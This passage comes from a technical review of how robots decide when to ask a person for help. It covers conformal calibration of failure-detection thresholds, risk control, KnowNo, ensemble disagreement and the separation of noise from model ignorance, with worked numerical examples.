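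FIPER's balanced accuracy averaged 78 percent, compared with 69 percent for Xu and colleagues' score, which measures how unusual an observation is. STAC, an earlier method that checks whether each new plan agrees with the last one, averaged 68 percent. FIPER's action score alone reached 74 percent, and its observation score alone reached 67 percent. The researchers chose each method's threshold type and number of recent steps based on its results on these tasks, so all the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

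### Foresight on longer tasks

A toy on the table is normal before the robot tries to grasp it but suggests a missed grasp after the robot has tried to lift it. *Foresight* therefore scores an episode by its history. A network called a world model uses recent camera images and the robot's planned actions to predict features of the coming scene. A second network uses all the predictions so far to output a failure score between 0 and 1.

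The threshold is a band that the researchers calibrated on successful episodes. But they trained the second network on both successes and failures, so the method as a whole still needs failure data.

They tested it on three sets of simulated tasks. LIBERO-Long involves moving household objects on and around a table, ManiSkill-Long includes stacking six cubes, and BEHAVIOR-1K has a mobile robot do chores such as cooking hot dogs.

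| Tasks | Average steps | False-alarm limit used | Balanced accuracy, Foresight | Balanced accuracy, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 253 | 2% | 94% | 88% |
| ManiSkill-Long | 1,484 | 2% | 80% | 77% |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 8,557 | 20% | 78% | 64% |

Foresight's lead was largest on the longest tasks. Xu and colleagues' method, adapted for this comparison, had a balanced accuracy of 82 percent on LIBERO-Long but only 50 and 52 percent on the other two sets, about the same as guessing.

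The researchers chose the false-alarm limits in the table by trying values from 2 to 90 percent and keeping the one with the highest balanced accuracy for each method and set of tasks, rather than setting them in advance. A 2 percent limit needs at least 49 successes for calibration. Judging by how the researchers divided their data, they would have had about 25 on LIBERO-Long and 10 on ManiSkill-Long. With 10 successes, a finite threshold can't guarantee a limit below 1 in 11, or about 9 percent.

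Balanced accuracy also doesn't show the false-alarm rate. On BEHAVIOR-1K, a balanced accuracy of 78 percent means that the false-alarm rate and the share of missed failures add up to 44 percent, but the split could be 4 and 40 or the reverse. Those two cases would put very different burdens on an operator. The measure also doesn't reflect when an alarm comes, and one near the end of a failed episode may be too late to help. On a high-end graphics processor, computing Foresight's predictions adds 0.18 seconds each time the robot plans.

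### How ensemble disagreement compares

Conformal prediction works with any score, including the variance between policies in an ensemble. Neither FIPER nor Foresight included an ensemble among its baselines. Xu and colleagues left ensembles out because they take a lot of compute to run and because earlier work had found that the random-network method performed better.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* found the opposite with robot policies. These policies turn random noise into a movement through a series of small adjustments. The disagreement score measures how much two policies differ in the adjustments they would make. The researchers set every method's threshold at the 0.9 quantile of the highest score per episode, using 20 successful episodes for each simulated task and 10 for each real one.

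Disagreement between the two policies had a balanced accuracy of 72 percent, 8 points above the best rival, Xu and colleagues' score. It raised false alarms in 19 percent of successes, compared with 42 percent for that score and 46 percent for FIPER's observation score. Its balanced accuracy and false alarm rate imply that it caught about 63 percent of failures. FIPER's action score had a balanced accuracy of 61 percent. The researchers tested FIPER's two scores separately, so it is unclear whether an ensemble of them would beat the combined alarm.

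The ensemble's false-alarm rate was also well above the nominal 10 percent. Conditions had changed in two of the three test settings, and the threshold lacked the correction for small samples. If the 0.9 quantile of 20 scores is the 18th smallest, using it as the threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 14 percent even when conditions stay the same.

On the real robot, increasing the ensemble from two policies to four raised balanced accuracy from 73 to 78 percent, but it also raised the extra computation time per decision from 89 to 251 milliseconds. This was on top of the 170 milliseconds the robot needed to plan its actions.

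Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid training several policies. In *Coherent Moment Propagation*, they estimate how much a single policy's actions would vary if its weights took other values consistent with the training data. They used FIPER's test procedure with 20 calibration episodes per task. Ensembles of two separately trained policies still performed best on the simulated robomimic tasks. On the simulated LIBERO-90 tasks, the best single-policy estimate was 79 percent accurate and raised its alarms, on average, 47 percent of the way through the maximum episode length. It took 1.85 seconds per decision. Even the fastest single-policy estimate took half a second, which is too slow for a robot that has to react quickly.

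### Useless scores and unknown request rates

A score can meet the false-alarm limit and still be useless for detecting failures. Suppose a robot draws a random number at the start of each episode and uses it as the score. With the threshold at the 49th smallest of 50 such numbers, the false-alarm rate is 3.9 percent, which matches the proof. But the robot also asks for help in only 3.9 percent of the episodes that would fail. Calibration can't reveal this because the calibration set contains no failures.

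Real scores can come close to this. When Römer and colleagues tested Xu and colleagues' score on pushing the T-shaped object, it flagged only 7 percent of successes but also only 17 percent of failures. On block sorting, STAC did worse than a random number would, flagging 14 percent of successes and 9 percent of failures.

A designer therefore still needs some failures to check that the score works, though far fewer than it takes to set a threshold for 95 percent sensitivity. The random score above would catch 3 or more of 10 failures less than 1 percent of the time, so a score that catches 7 of 10 is clearly better than chance.

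The false-alarm limit doesn't determine the request rate, because the robot also asks for help in episodes that would fail. With a false-alarm limit of 5 percent, a robot that would fail in 5 percent of episodes asks for help in at most 9.75 percent of them, while one that would fail in 40 percent could ask in up to 43 percent. Unlike a fixed request rate, a false-alarm limit lets a robot that fails more often get more help, but the team can't work out how many operators it needs without estimating how often the robot will fail.

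## Setting the threshold to limit failures or spending with a guarantee

The people responsible for a robot usually care less about its false-alarm rate than about how often it fails without warning anyone, or how much human help costs. A designer can limit these outcomes directly if the calibration data include them. Limiting missed failures therefore requires recorded failures or, as *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out, assumptions about the unfamiliar conditions the robot may meet.

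### Ranking the scores of past failures

Suppose a robot has failed in 19 unaided episodes, and the designer wants it to miss at most 10 percent of future failures. As in the sensitivity rule, each episode's score is its highest disagreement score while help could still work. The robot asks for help whenever its current disagreement score reaches the second-lowest of these 19 episode scores. If the lowest three are 0.006, 0.009 and 0.014, the threshold is 0.009.

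If the next episode that would fail is exchangeable with the 19 recorded failures, its score is equally likely to take any of 20 places in the ranking, by the same argument as for false alarms. The robot misses this failure only if the score is below 0.009. At most one recorded score can then be lower, so the new score is in one of the two lowest places. The chance of this is 2/20, or 10 percent.

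For n recorded failures and a limit of ε, the threshold is the kth-lowest failure score, where

k = ε × (n + 1), rounded down

The minimum numbers are the same as for successes, for example 19 for a 5 percent limit. With fewer than that, k is zero and the robot can meet the limit only by always asking.

The binomial bound needs 59 failures, all caught, to support a claim of 95 percent sensitivity, while ranking needs only 19. But ranking gives a weaker guarantee, because its limit on the miss rate, like the one on false alarms, holds only on average over calibration sets. If the threshold is the second-lowest of 19 scores, there is a 42 percent chance that the true miss rate is above 10 percent.

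*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) combined this method with a simulator to tune warnings for drivers and for a robot that grasps objects. The share of unsafe situations that triggered no alert stayed within the limit. False alarms were also rare, but the method doesn't guarantee that. A random score would also meet the 10 percent limit, but the robot would ask for help in 90 percent of the episodes in which it would have succeeded.

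The warning system in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) compares each state the robot reaches with recorded data and raises an alert if the nearest match is close enough. The researchers proved that the miss limit covers whole episodes, even though the robot checks every state. Checking earlier states can only add alerts, so an episode that ends in an unsafe state can go without an alert only if that final state raises none, and the calibration limits how often this happens. However, the guarantee still holds if the only alert comes in the final state, when it may be too late to help.

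The same paper converts the miss rate into the rate of missed failures across all episodes. If a robot fails in 20 percent of episodes and misses at most 10 percent of those failures, at most 2 percent of its episodes end in a missed failure. To lower this limit to 1 percent, the designer has to set the miss limit at 5 percent, which can increase false alarms.

### KnowNo and the step from coverage to success

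A robot that plans with a language model can use the model's confidence in several possible actions instead of a disagreement score. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a system called KnowNo for such robots. In one of their examples, a person tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo works as follows:

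1. The language model writes four candidate actions, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probability it assigns to each letter is its confidence in that option.
3. The robot keeps every option whose confidence reaches a calibrated threshold.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If there are several, it asks a person, who picks the right one or stops the robot if the right one isn't there.

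The researchers calibrated the threshold on 400 scenarios after labelling the correct option in each. The labelling took about 1.5 hours for tasks with one planning step and 4 hours for longer ones. The designer uses the same ranking method as for failures, but ranks the model's confidence in the correct option. For a 15 percent limit, k is 0.15 × 401, rounded down to 60, so the threshold is the 60th-lowest confidence.

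Suppose the probability cutoff is 0.20. If the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30, both stay in the set and the robot asks for help. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.10, only the plastic bowl stays and the robot acts.

Ren and colleagues used a stricter threshold because they wanted the limit to hold with 99 percent confidence for the particular calibration set they collected. For a 15 percent limit, a binomial calculation sets the threshold at the 44th-lowest confidence instead of the 60th.

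The calibration guarantees coverage: the set contains the correct option in at least 85 percent of new scenarios. To extend this guarantee to task success, the researchers assume that the person always picks the correct option if it is in the set, and that the robot then carries it out properly. Under these assumptions, the robot fails only when the correct option is missing from the set, so it succeeds at least 85 percent of the time. Some of the remaining failures do no damage, because a person who sees only wrong options stops the robot.

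For tasks with several steps, each calibration example is a whole sequence of correct actions, and its score is the model's lowest confidence in any of them.

The table shows results on two real robots. One sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, and the other moved or threw away objects in an office kitchen. Simple Set, which has no guarantee, adds options in order of confidence until their combined confidence reaches a target. The researchers tuned it to choose the right plan as often as KnowNo did in simulation.

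| | Target | Right plan | Task success | Steps with a request | Episodes with a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Sorting, Simple Set | – | 76% | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting, no help | – | 41% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | – | 87% | 75% | 81% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | – | 62% | 51% | 0% | 0% |

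KnowNo met its target for choosing the right plan in both tasks. But the robot completed only 76 percent of the kitchen tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. KnowNo also needed a lot of help, with at least one request in 92 percent of the sorting episodes.

The method puts no limit on requests. If the model's probabilities are correct, the method minimises the average number of options in the set, but not necessarily how often the set contains more than one. When the researchers replaced the language model, PaLM 2, with GPT-3.5 in the kitchen task, the share of correct plans stayed at 87 percent, but the request rate rose from 67 to 86 percent. GPT-3.5 tended to favour the letters D and E whatever options they labelled, and the calibration compensated for this bias by triggering more requests.

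Ren and colleagues also tried a kind of ensemble in simulation. They ran the model 20 times with different examples in its instructions and used the share of runs that chose each option as the confidence in that option. This worked well at looser limits but took 20 times as much computation. In some scenarios, none of the 20 runs chose the right option, so more help stopped improving the results beyond a certain point.

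Later work addresses several of KnowNo's assumptions separately. KnowNo assumes that the robot will carry out its chosen action successfully, while FIPER and Foresight look for failures during execution. Pathak and Krishna's calculation allows for a person who gives useless or wrong answers. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* adjusts its uncertainty estimates as a person answers, whereas KnowNo sets its threshold once.

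### Three procedures for limiting an average loss

Under a limit on missed failures, a spilled drink counts the same as a broken arm. Risk control limits the average of a numerical loss that the designer assigns to each outcome. The loss could be 1 for a missed failure and 0 otherwise, or the minutes someone spends cleaning up.

*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure designed for classifiers that return a set of possible labels, where a larger set is more cautious. For a robot, a lower threshold is more cautious. The designer calculates an upper confidence bound on the average loss at each threshold, then picks the highest threshold where the bound is below the limit both there and at every lower threshold. If the bounds have 95 percent confidence, there is at most a 5 percent chance that the true average loss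 at the chosen threshold exceeds the limit.

The choice of bound affects which limits can be confirmed. The simplest bound adds √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) to the observed average, where δ is the permitted chance of error. With 500 episodes and a δ of 5 percent, this adds 5.5 percentage points, so it could not confirm a 3 percent limit even if the robot had missed nothing. Bates and colleagues recommend an exact binomial calculation instead when the loss is always 0 or 1.

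*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats each threshold as a hypothesis to test. The p-value is the chance of observing an average loss this low if the true average were at the limit, and a threshold passes if its p-value is small enough. To correct for testing many thresholds, the designer can divide δ among them, as when testing several versions of a score. Alternatively, the designer can fix the order of the tests beforehand, starting with the threshold most likely to pass, and stop at the first failure. Every test can then use the full δ. With either correction, the designer may use any threshold that passed, such as the one with the fewest requests.

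**Conformal risk control.** Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, replace the confidence bound with a small correction. The designer picks the least cautious threshold that satisfies

(n × average loss + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of calibration episodes, B is the largest possible loss in one episode and α is the limit.

To see why this works, suppose the designer knew the new episode's loss at every threshold and chose the threshold using all n + 1 episodes. Since the new episode is equally likely to be any one of them, its expected loss would be at most α. The designer doesn't know the new loss, so the formula uses the worst case, B. This can only make the threshold more cautious, and a more cautious threshold never increases the loss. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that when the loss is always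 0 or 1, the formula gives the same threshold as conformal prediction.

The table applies these procedures to the invented calibration set from the sensitivity rule, in which 100 of 500 episodes failed. The loss is 1 for a missed failure and 0 otherwise, and the limit on missed failures is 3 percent of all episodes.

| Threshold | Missed failures | Conformal risk control formula | Upper bound, 95% confidence | Episodes with a request |
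|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.050 | 40 | 8.2% | 10.3% | 14% |
| 0.030 | 20 | 4.2% | 5.8% | 22% |
| 0.015 | 10 | 2.2% | 3.4% | 32% |
| 0.008 | 5 | 1.2% | 2.1% | 43% |
| 0.004 | 1 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 64% |

Conformal risk control gives a threshold of 0.015. Risk-controlling prediction sets give 0.008, because at 0.015 the true rate could be as high as 3.4 percent. Learn then Test also gives 0.008, where the p-value is 0.25 percent, compared with 11.5 percent at 0.015. The lower threshold provides more confidence but adds about 11 requests per 100 episodes.

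Like conformal prediction, conformal risk control guarantees its limit only on average over calibration sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues used it to outline growths in images of the gut, with the aim of missing at most 10 percent of each growth on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed had a mean of 9.87 percent and a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits exceeded 10 percent. The other two procedures limit how often this happens, but they assume that calibration episodes are independent, while conformal risk control only needs them to be exchangeable.

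The correction B/(n + 1) becomes important when a single failure can be very costly. Suppose the loss is the time spent cleaning up after a missed failure, which is never more than 20 minutes, and the limit is an average of 0.5 minutes per episode. With 199 calibration episodes, a threshold with an observed average of 0.45 minutes fails:

(199 × 0.45 + 20) / 200 = 0.55

A lower threshold, with an average of 0.38 minutes, gives 0.48 minutes and passes. If the worst cleanup could take 120 minutes, the correction alone would be 0.6 minutes, and no threshold would pass without more calibration episodes.

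### When more requests can make the loss worse

Conformal risk control requires that the loss in every episode never rise as the threshold gets more cautious. Missed failures meet this condition because lowering the threshold can only add requests for help. The overall failure rate may not meet it, since help can turn a success into a failure, as happened in Nishio's handover test at a very low threshold.

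If the loss can rise as well as fall, the formula may give no protection. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for some such losses, the expected loss at the chosen threshold is almost as high as B, whatever the limit. They suggest replacing the loss at each threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee but works well only if the loss nearly always moves in one direction. In the handover test, 17.2 percent of episodes failed at the very low threshold, so this method would assign every higher threshold a failure rate of at least 17.2 percent, unless the designer had excluded such low thresholds beforehand.

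Learn then Test doesn't have this problem because it tests each threshold separately. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof behind conformal risk control depends on stability, which means roughly that including one more episode has little effect on the loss at the chosen threshold. A loss that moves in one direction is one way to get stability. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives guarantees for other losses when the designer chooses from a fixed list of thresholds and the calibration set is large compared with the list. For losses that do move in one direction, *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows how to improve the standard procedure while keeping its guarantee.

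### CodeRescue's limit on average cost

Conformal risk control can also treat spending as the loss. *CodeRescue* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used it this way to keep a coding agent within a budget. When code from a cheap language model fails its tests, a trained router chooses whether the cheap model should repair the code using the error message, the cheap model should start again with a new plan, or a stronger and more expensive model should take over.

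The router gives each action a score s and chooses the action with the highest value of

s − λ × cost

This λ is an extra charge on spending, like the one that kept the robot within 200 requests in the cost rule. Raising λ never makes the router choose a more expensive action for the same problem, so the cost can only fall or stay the same, as the guarantee requires. He and colleagues pick the smallest λ that satisfies the conformal risk control formula, with the budget as α and the highest possible cost of one action as B. To change the budget, they look up a new λ in a stored table, without retraining the router.

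They calibrated λ on 360 failed attempts and tested it on another 360. The costs are averages per failed attempt, in thousandths of a dollar.

| | Problems solved | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always start again with the cheap model | 45.3% | 1.59 |
| Always use the strong model | 68.6% | 7.22 |
| Router, lowest-cost setting reported | 48.6% | 1.43 |
| Router, medium budget | 71.7% | 2.56 |
| Router, no budget | 81.7% | 5.51 |

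With the medium budget, the router solved slightly more problems than the strong model, at 35 percent of the cost. But the guarantee covers only the average cost. The share of problems solved doesn't always rise with spending. On two of the four difficulty levels in one set of programming problems, cheaper settings solved more than the router did with no budget limit.

### Value-filtered decoding's limit on unnecessary changes

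*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) limits how often a safety filter changes responses that were already safe. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each candidate token, a second network estimates the chance that the finished response will be safe, and the filter rejects the token if the estimate is below a threshold, c.

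If the estimates were exactly right, a theorem would give the limit without any calibration. For a model whose response to every prompt has a 90 percent chance of being safe, a threshold of c = 0.3 would disturb at most 4.8 percent of safe responses:

(0.3 / 0.7) × (0.1 / 0.9) = 0.048

Because the estimates have errors, Einbinder and colleagues use conformal risk control instead. They record the lowest estimate for each safe response in a set, then choose the highest c that keeps the share of safe responses changed unnecessarily within the limit. The calculation is the same as for a limit on false alarms, except that low scores trigger the intervention. The limit holds no matter how poor the estimates are, but poor estimates lead to a lower c, which lets more unsafe responses through.

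In their experiments, the actual rate of unnecessary changes closely followed the limit. In one comparison on three sets of prompts, the share of harmless responses, as judged by another language model, rose from 84 to 93.5 percent on the first set, from 76 to 93.5 percent on the second, and from 86 to 92.5 percent on the third. But the researchers chose the limits in that comparison to match a rival method, and those limits allowed changes to as many as 45, 85 and 65 percent of safe responses, respectively. The guarantee was valid, but no operator would accept such limits if each change took a person's time.

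CodeRescue limits the money spent on language models, and value-filtered decoding limits automatic changes to text. No person answers requests in either system, so neither budget limits human time.

In principle, conformal risk control could limit the average minutes of human help per episode. The designer would have to know how many minutes of help each calibration episode would have needed at each threshold, and the most that any episode could need. Help time would also have to stay the same or fall in every episode as the threshold rises. It may not, because a robot that asks later may have made a bigger mess and need more help.

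### Two limits that no threshold can meet

A team usually wants to limit both failures and requests. With a single threshold, reducing one tends to increase the other, and whether any threshold can satisfy both limits depends on the quality of the score. In the calibration set above, the robot would fail in 20 percent of episodes. The next table shows the lowest possible rate of missed failures if the team can answer requests in 30 percent of episodes.

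| Score | Missed failures, as a share of all episodes |
|---|---|
| Perfect ranking | 0% |
| Disagreement score in the example | about 2.4% |
| Random number | 14% |

With the example's disagreement score, the team therefore can't limit missed failures to 2 percent of episodes while also limiting requests to 30 percent. No calibration method can change that, because calibration only chooses a point on the score's curve.

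Angelopoulos and colleagues extend Learn then Test to several limits by calculating a p-value for each one and using the largest, so a threshold passes only if it passes for every limit. They tested this on an image classifier that could reject at most 5 percent of ordinary images and, when it answered, could leave out the true label at most 1 percent of the time. With 8,000 calibration images and δ at 10 percent, one version of the method exceeded its limits in 10 percent of the random splits, as intended. But the classifier had a separate threshold for each decision, so the designers could adjust rejections and answers separately, which they couldn't do for a robot with only one threshold.

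If no setting passes, Learn then Test returns none. This may mean that the limits are impossible to meet, or only that the calibration set is too small. Suppose the team relaxes its limits to 3 percent for missed failures and 35 percent for requests. At the threshold of 0.015, the 500 calibration episodes include 10 missed failures (2 percent) and 162 requests (32.4 percent). Both rates are within their limits, but the p-values are 11.5 and 12 percent, so the threshold fails the test. With the same rates in 2,000 episodes, the p-values would be about 0.4 and 0.8 percent, and the threshold would pass.

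A report that finds the limits infeasible should also include the lowest failure rate the team can achieve within its request limit and the request rate it would need to meet its failure limit, both with confidence intervals. If the intervals allow a threshold that meets both limits, the team should collect more episodes. Otherwise, it needs a better score, a better robot, more operators or a looser limit.

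If no threshold satisfies its formula, conformal risk control uses the most cautious setting available instead of stopping. For a limit on missed failures, that means asking for help in every episode, and a team that doesn't check for this case might not find out until the requests start arriving.

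## Whether noise in the task should trigger requests

A team that can't meet its limits on both failures and requests may need a better score. One candidate is a disagreement score that excludes the part caused by aleatoric noise. Researchers disagree about whether this is an improvement. Some think requests in noisy states are wasted, because a person's answer can't remove the noise. Others think a risky state merits help regardless of the cause.

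### How noise gets into a disagreement score

If people's demonstrations differ in the same state, perhaps because their hands are unsteady, the effect on the disagreement score depends on what the policies output.

Some policies sample their actions from a learned distribution. The actions of five such policies vary about as much as the demonstrators' did, no matter how many demonstrations the policies learned from.

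Other policies output the mean action, which involves no random draw, but noise in the demonstrated actions still affects them through training. Each policy learns from its own resampled copy of the demonstrations, so it averages a slightly different set of noisy actions. If the data contain n actions for a state, with a standard deviation of σ, the policies' means differ by roughly σ/√n.

Consider a noisy state and a quiet one, with invented numbers:

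- The noisy state has a σ of 1.0 and appears 100 times in the data, so the policies differ by about 1.0/√100 = 0.1.
- The quiet state has a σ of 0.1 and appears 4 times, so they differ by about 0.1/√4 = 0.05.

Squaring the differences of 0.1 and 0.05 gives disagreement scores of 0.01 and 0.0025. With a single threshold of 0.005, the robot asks for help in the noisy state, which it has seen 100 times, and acts alone in the other state, which it has seen 4 times. The robot would need 300 more answers in the noisy state to bring the difference there down to 0.05. If the policies output sampled actions, the imbalance is worse. The differences are then about 1.0 and 0.11, and no number of answers would bring the difference in the noisy state below 1.0.

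The problem comes from noise that varies between states. If σ were the same everywhere, σ/√n would rank the states by how rarely the robot had seen them. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise states that differences in predictive variance between states mainly reflect gaps in the model's knowledge when noise is constant, but reflect both those gaps and the noise when noise depends on the state. A quantile threshold, unlike a fixed one, also cancels out any constant amount that noise adds to every score.

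Real networks don't follow σ/√n exactly, because they also learn from neighbouring states. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) describes an experiment that randomly changed the labels of 1 to 75 percent of the examples in a small classification task. The epistemic estimate rose slightly for a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) but stayed very low for an ensemble of neural networks, although both used resampled data. The experiment measured entropy, not the variance of actions, so it doesn't rule out the effect in robots. A designer can check by adding noise to the labels in a well-covered part of the task, retraining the ensemble and measuring how far the scores rise.

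### Two good ways around an obstacle

Demonstrations can also vary because more than one action is correct. Suppose the robot passes an obstacle on the left in 50 demonstrations, recorded as −1, and on the right in another 50, recorded as +1. The standard deviation is 1.0, as in the noisy state. If three of five policies choose left and two choose right, the variance is 0.96, and the robot asks for help even though either side would work.

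Policies that output means have a worse problem. Their outputs all lie near zero and differ by only about 0.1, so they agree on driving straight at the obstacle. With a threshold of 0.05, the robot would do so without requesting help.

Menda and colleagues avoided this case in EnsembleDAgger by assuming that the expert mostly favours one action in each state. Yang (2026), in *ElevateHead*, tested policies without that assumption. On a controlled task with two valid routes and nothing in the state to favour either, policies that sampled one route had a success rate 72 percentage points higher than a policy that averaged them. This advantage did not recur on Yang's other tasks.

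A policy that samples again at every step can also switch sides halfway. Yang's method therefore chooses once, at a learned decision point, and keeps that choice for the rest of the episode. A user can set the choice too, so a designer using this method could give all five policies the same choice before computing the variance. If they were all set to pass on the left, the score would measure disagreement about how to do that rather than about which side to take.

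### Splitting the variance

The usual way to separate noise from ignorance is to have each policy k output a mean μₖ and a variance σₖ² instead of a single action. Now pick a policy at random and draw an action a from its distribution. If m is the average of all the means, then

a − m = (a − μₖ) + (μₖ − m)

Squaring this and averaging over policy k's draws gives σₖ² + (μₖ − m)². The cross term vanishes because a − μₖ averages zero. Averaging over the policies then gives the law of total variance:

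total variance = average of σₖ² + variance of μₖ

The average of σₖ² estimates the aleatoric part, since it is the noise that the policies predict. The variance of μₖ estimates the epistemic part, since it is the disagreement between their means. For the two example states, the split looks like this:

| | Noisy state | Quiet state |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric variance | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Epistemic variance | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
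| Total variance | 1.01 | 0.0125 |
| Epistemic variance divided by aleatoric | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Fall in epistemic variance after one more answer | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |

The epistemic variance is still four times higher in the noisy state. This is correct, because the policies estimate the mean action less precisely there. But one more answer would reduce the epistemic variance five times as much in the quiet state as in the noisy one.

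Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, applied this kind of split to agents that learn from rewards by trial and error. They argue that epistemic uncertainty should fall as an agent trains and should be higher in environments very unlike the training one. They also expect an agent to learn faster if it explores areas of high epistemic uncertainty rather than noisy ones, which may be uninformative or dangerous. However, they found no clear theoretical or experimental evidence that an ensemble's uncertainty estimates stabilize with more data, and they note that a finite ensemble may give meaningless estimates for extreme inputs, which are among the states where warnings matter most for a robot.

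Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide the total uncertainty differently. Each of their networks predicts the distribution of an action's return (its total future reward) as a list of quantiles. The epistemic part is the variance between networks at each quantile, averaged over the quantiles. The aleatoric part is the variance within the list they get by averaging the networks' lists.

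The two methods can divide the same variance differently. Suppose network A predicts a low return of 0 and a high return of 10, while network B predicts 4 and 6. The total variance is 13. Both networks have a mean of 5, so the split by means assigns all 13 to noise and none to ignorance. The split by quantiles assigns 9 to noise and 4 to ignorance, because the networks disagree about how risky the action is. An agent that can't tell a safe action from a gamble may have good reason to ask for help, but a score based only on means would not reflect this disagreement.

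Clements and colleagues also proved that the spread of a single network's quantiles is a biased estimate of noise, because errors in the individual quantiles affect the spread. They use two independently trained networks instead. The covariance between the two networks' quantiles estimates the noise, because independent errors average out, and half the mean squared difference between the quantiles estimates the epistemic uncertainty.

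They tested this in a small grid world with a cliff. Wind on the ledge has a 5 percent chance of knocking the agent off. The route along the ledge has an average return of 4.8, while a safer route always returns 4. Agents with a penalty for noisy returns learned to take the safer route. The agent with the two-network estimate fell least often during training. The agent that relied on a single network's spread overestimated the noise and took longer to find the safer route. Separating noise from ignorance made learning safer in this task, where the agent had no one to ask.

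### Four corrections and their assumptions

The simplest correction is to train policies that predict distributions, then apply the threshold only to the variance of their means. This removes the randomness of sampled actions but leaves the σ/√n effect. It also assumes that the policies can learn how noisy each state is, which takes repeated examples in similar states because one demonstration isn't enough to establish whether its action was typical. If each policy predicts a single bell curve, its mean still falls in the middle of the obstacle.

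Another correction is to divide by the local noise. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, derive a score from how much one more observation would narrow an estimate. If the estimate has variance E and an observation has noise variance A, the variance after one observation is EA/(E + A). The information gained is

½ × ln(1 + E/A)

This is 0.005 in the noisy state and 0.11 in the quiet one, so it ranks the quiet state first.

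Carrasco-Davis and colleagues used the information score to decide which past experiences an agent should study again, not when it should ask a person. In one test, an agent estimated the rewards of five options with the same average reward but increasing noise. When it chose what to study by the size of its prediction errors, it studied the noisiest options too much. Choosing by the information score gave more accurate estimates and also did better than a simple count of past visits. On 57 Atari games, it led to a higher median game score than the rival methods.

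For requests, the ratio has a drawback because it measures proportional improvement. A state with a σ of 0.01 and 4 examples also has a ratio of 0.25, although the policies differ there by only 0.005, which may be too little to matter. A designer who cares about the size of the error can use the expected fall in epistemic variance instead:

E² / (E + A)

The last row of the table above covers this question. Both formulas need a good estimate of the noise, and an estimate too close to zero would make the ratio very large.

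A designer can also set a separate threshold for each region of the task, such as approaching an object, touching it and lifting it. If the noise is roughly constant within a region, the highest scores there mostly reflect a lack of data. Setting separate thresholds requires knowing where the noise changes and having enough scores in every region. If the designer sets them all to meet the same target request rate, the robot makes requests at that rate in every region, even one where it never fails.

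The remaining option is to ignore the actions and score how unfamiliar the state is. Firouzkouhi and colleagues do this by measuring its distance from states the expert has labelled. Noise in the actions can't affect this score, but the score assumes that nearby states need similar actions, which may be false when the ring is a few millimetres from the cylinder. Noisy sensors can also make a familiar state look unfamiliar.

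### Would a person act better?

Firouzkouhi and colleagues regard noise as a source of wasted requests, since disagreement can stay high in states that the data already cover well. By contrast, the simulated car in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) consults an expert when uncertainty from either noise or limited data is high, for example at a junction with a blocked view.

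The two sides partly have different purposes in mind. An answer can teach the robot something for later or prevent a failure now. Noise makes each answer less informative, so the objection to noise-triggered requests is strong when the purpose is learning. When the purpose is safety, the cost rule compares the chance of failure with and without help, so what matters is whether a person would act better in that state, regardless of whether the risk comes from noise or ignorance.

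The noisy state in the example shows why the variance alone can't determine whether the robot should ask for help. Suppose the best action is the average one and the demonstrations vary because people's hands shake. The robot's average is then off by about 0.1, while a person's next action would be off by about 1.0, so handing over control would make things worse. Now suppose the demonstrations vary because people are steering around a loose cable that the robot's camera can't see. The robot's average is then off by about 1.0 in a typical episode, while a person's action would be close to right. The disagreement score and the noise estimate are the same in both cases, but the robot should ask for help only in the case with the cable.

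| Situation | Would an answer improve later actions? | Would a person do better now? |
|---|---|---|
| The ring lies at an angle the robot has rarely seen | Yes | Usually |
| The robot can pass an obstacle on either side | Hardly | Not if the robot commits to one side |
| A worn gripper drops objects at random | No | Not with the same gripper |
| A person can see a cable that the robot's camera can't | Not without a better camera | Yes |

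The expert in Abouelazm and colleagues' experiments is a program that knows the state of every vehicle, so a junction that is uncertain for the car is not uncertain for the expert. A remote operator who sees only the car's camera images might do no better than the car. The experiments also didn't compare this rule with one that ignores noise, so they don't show how much the noise-triggered requests contributed.

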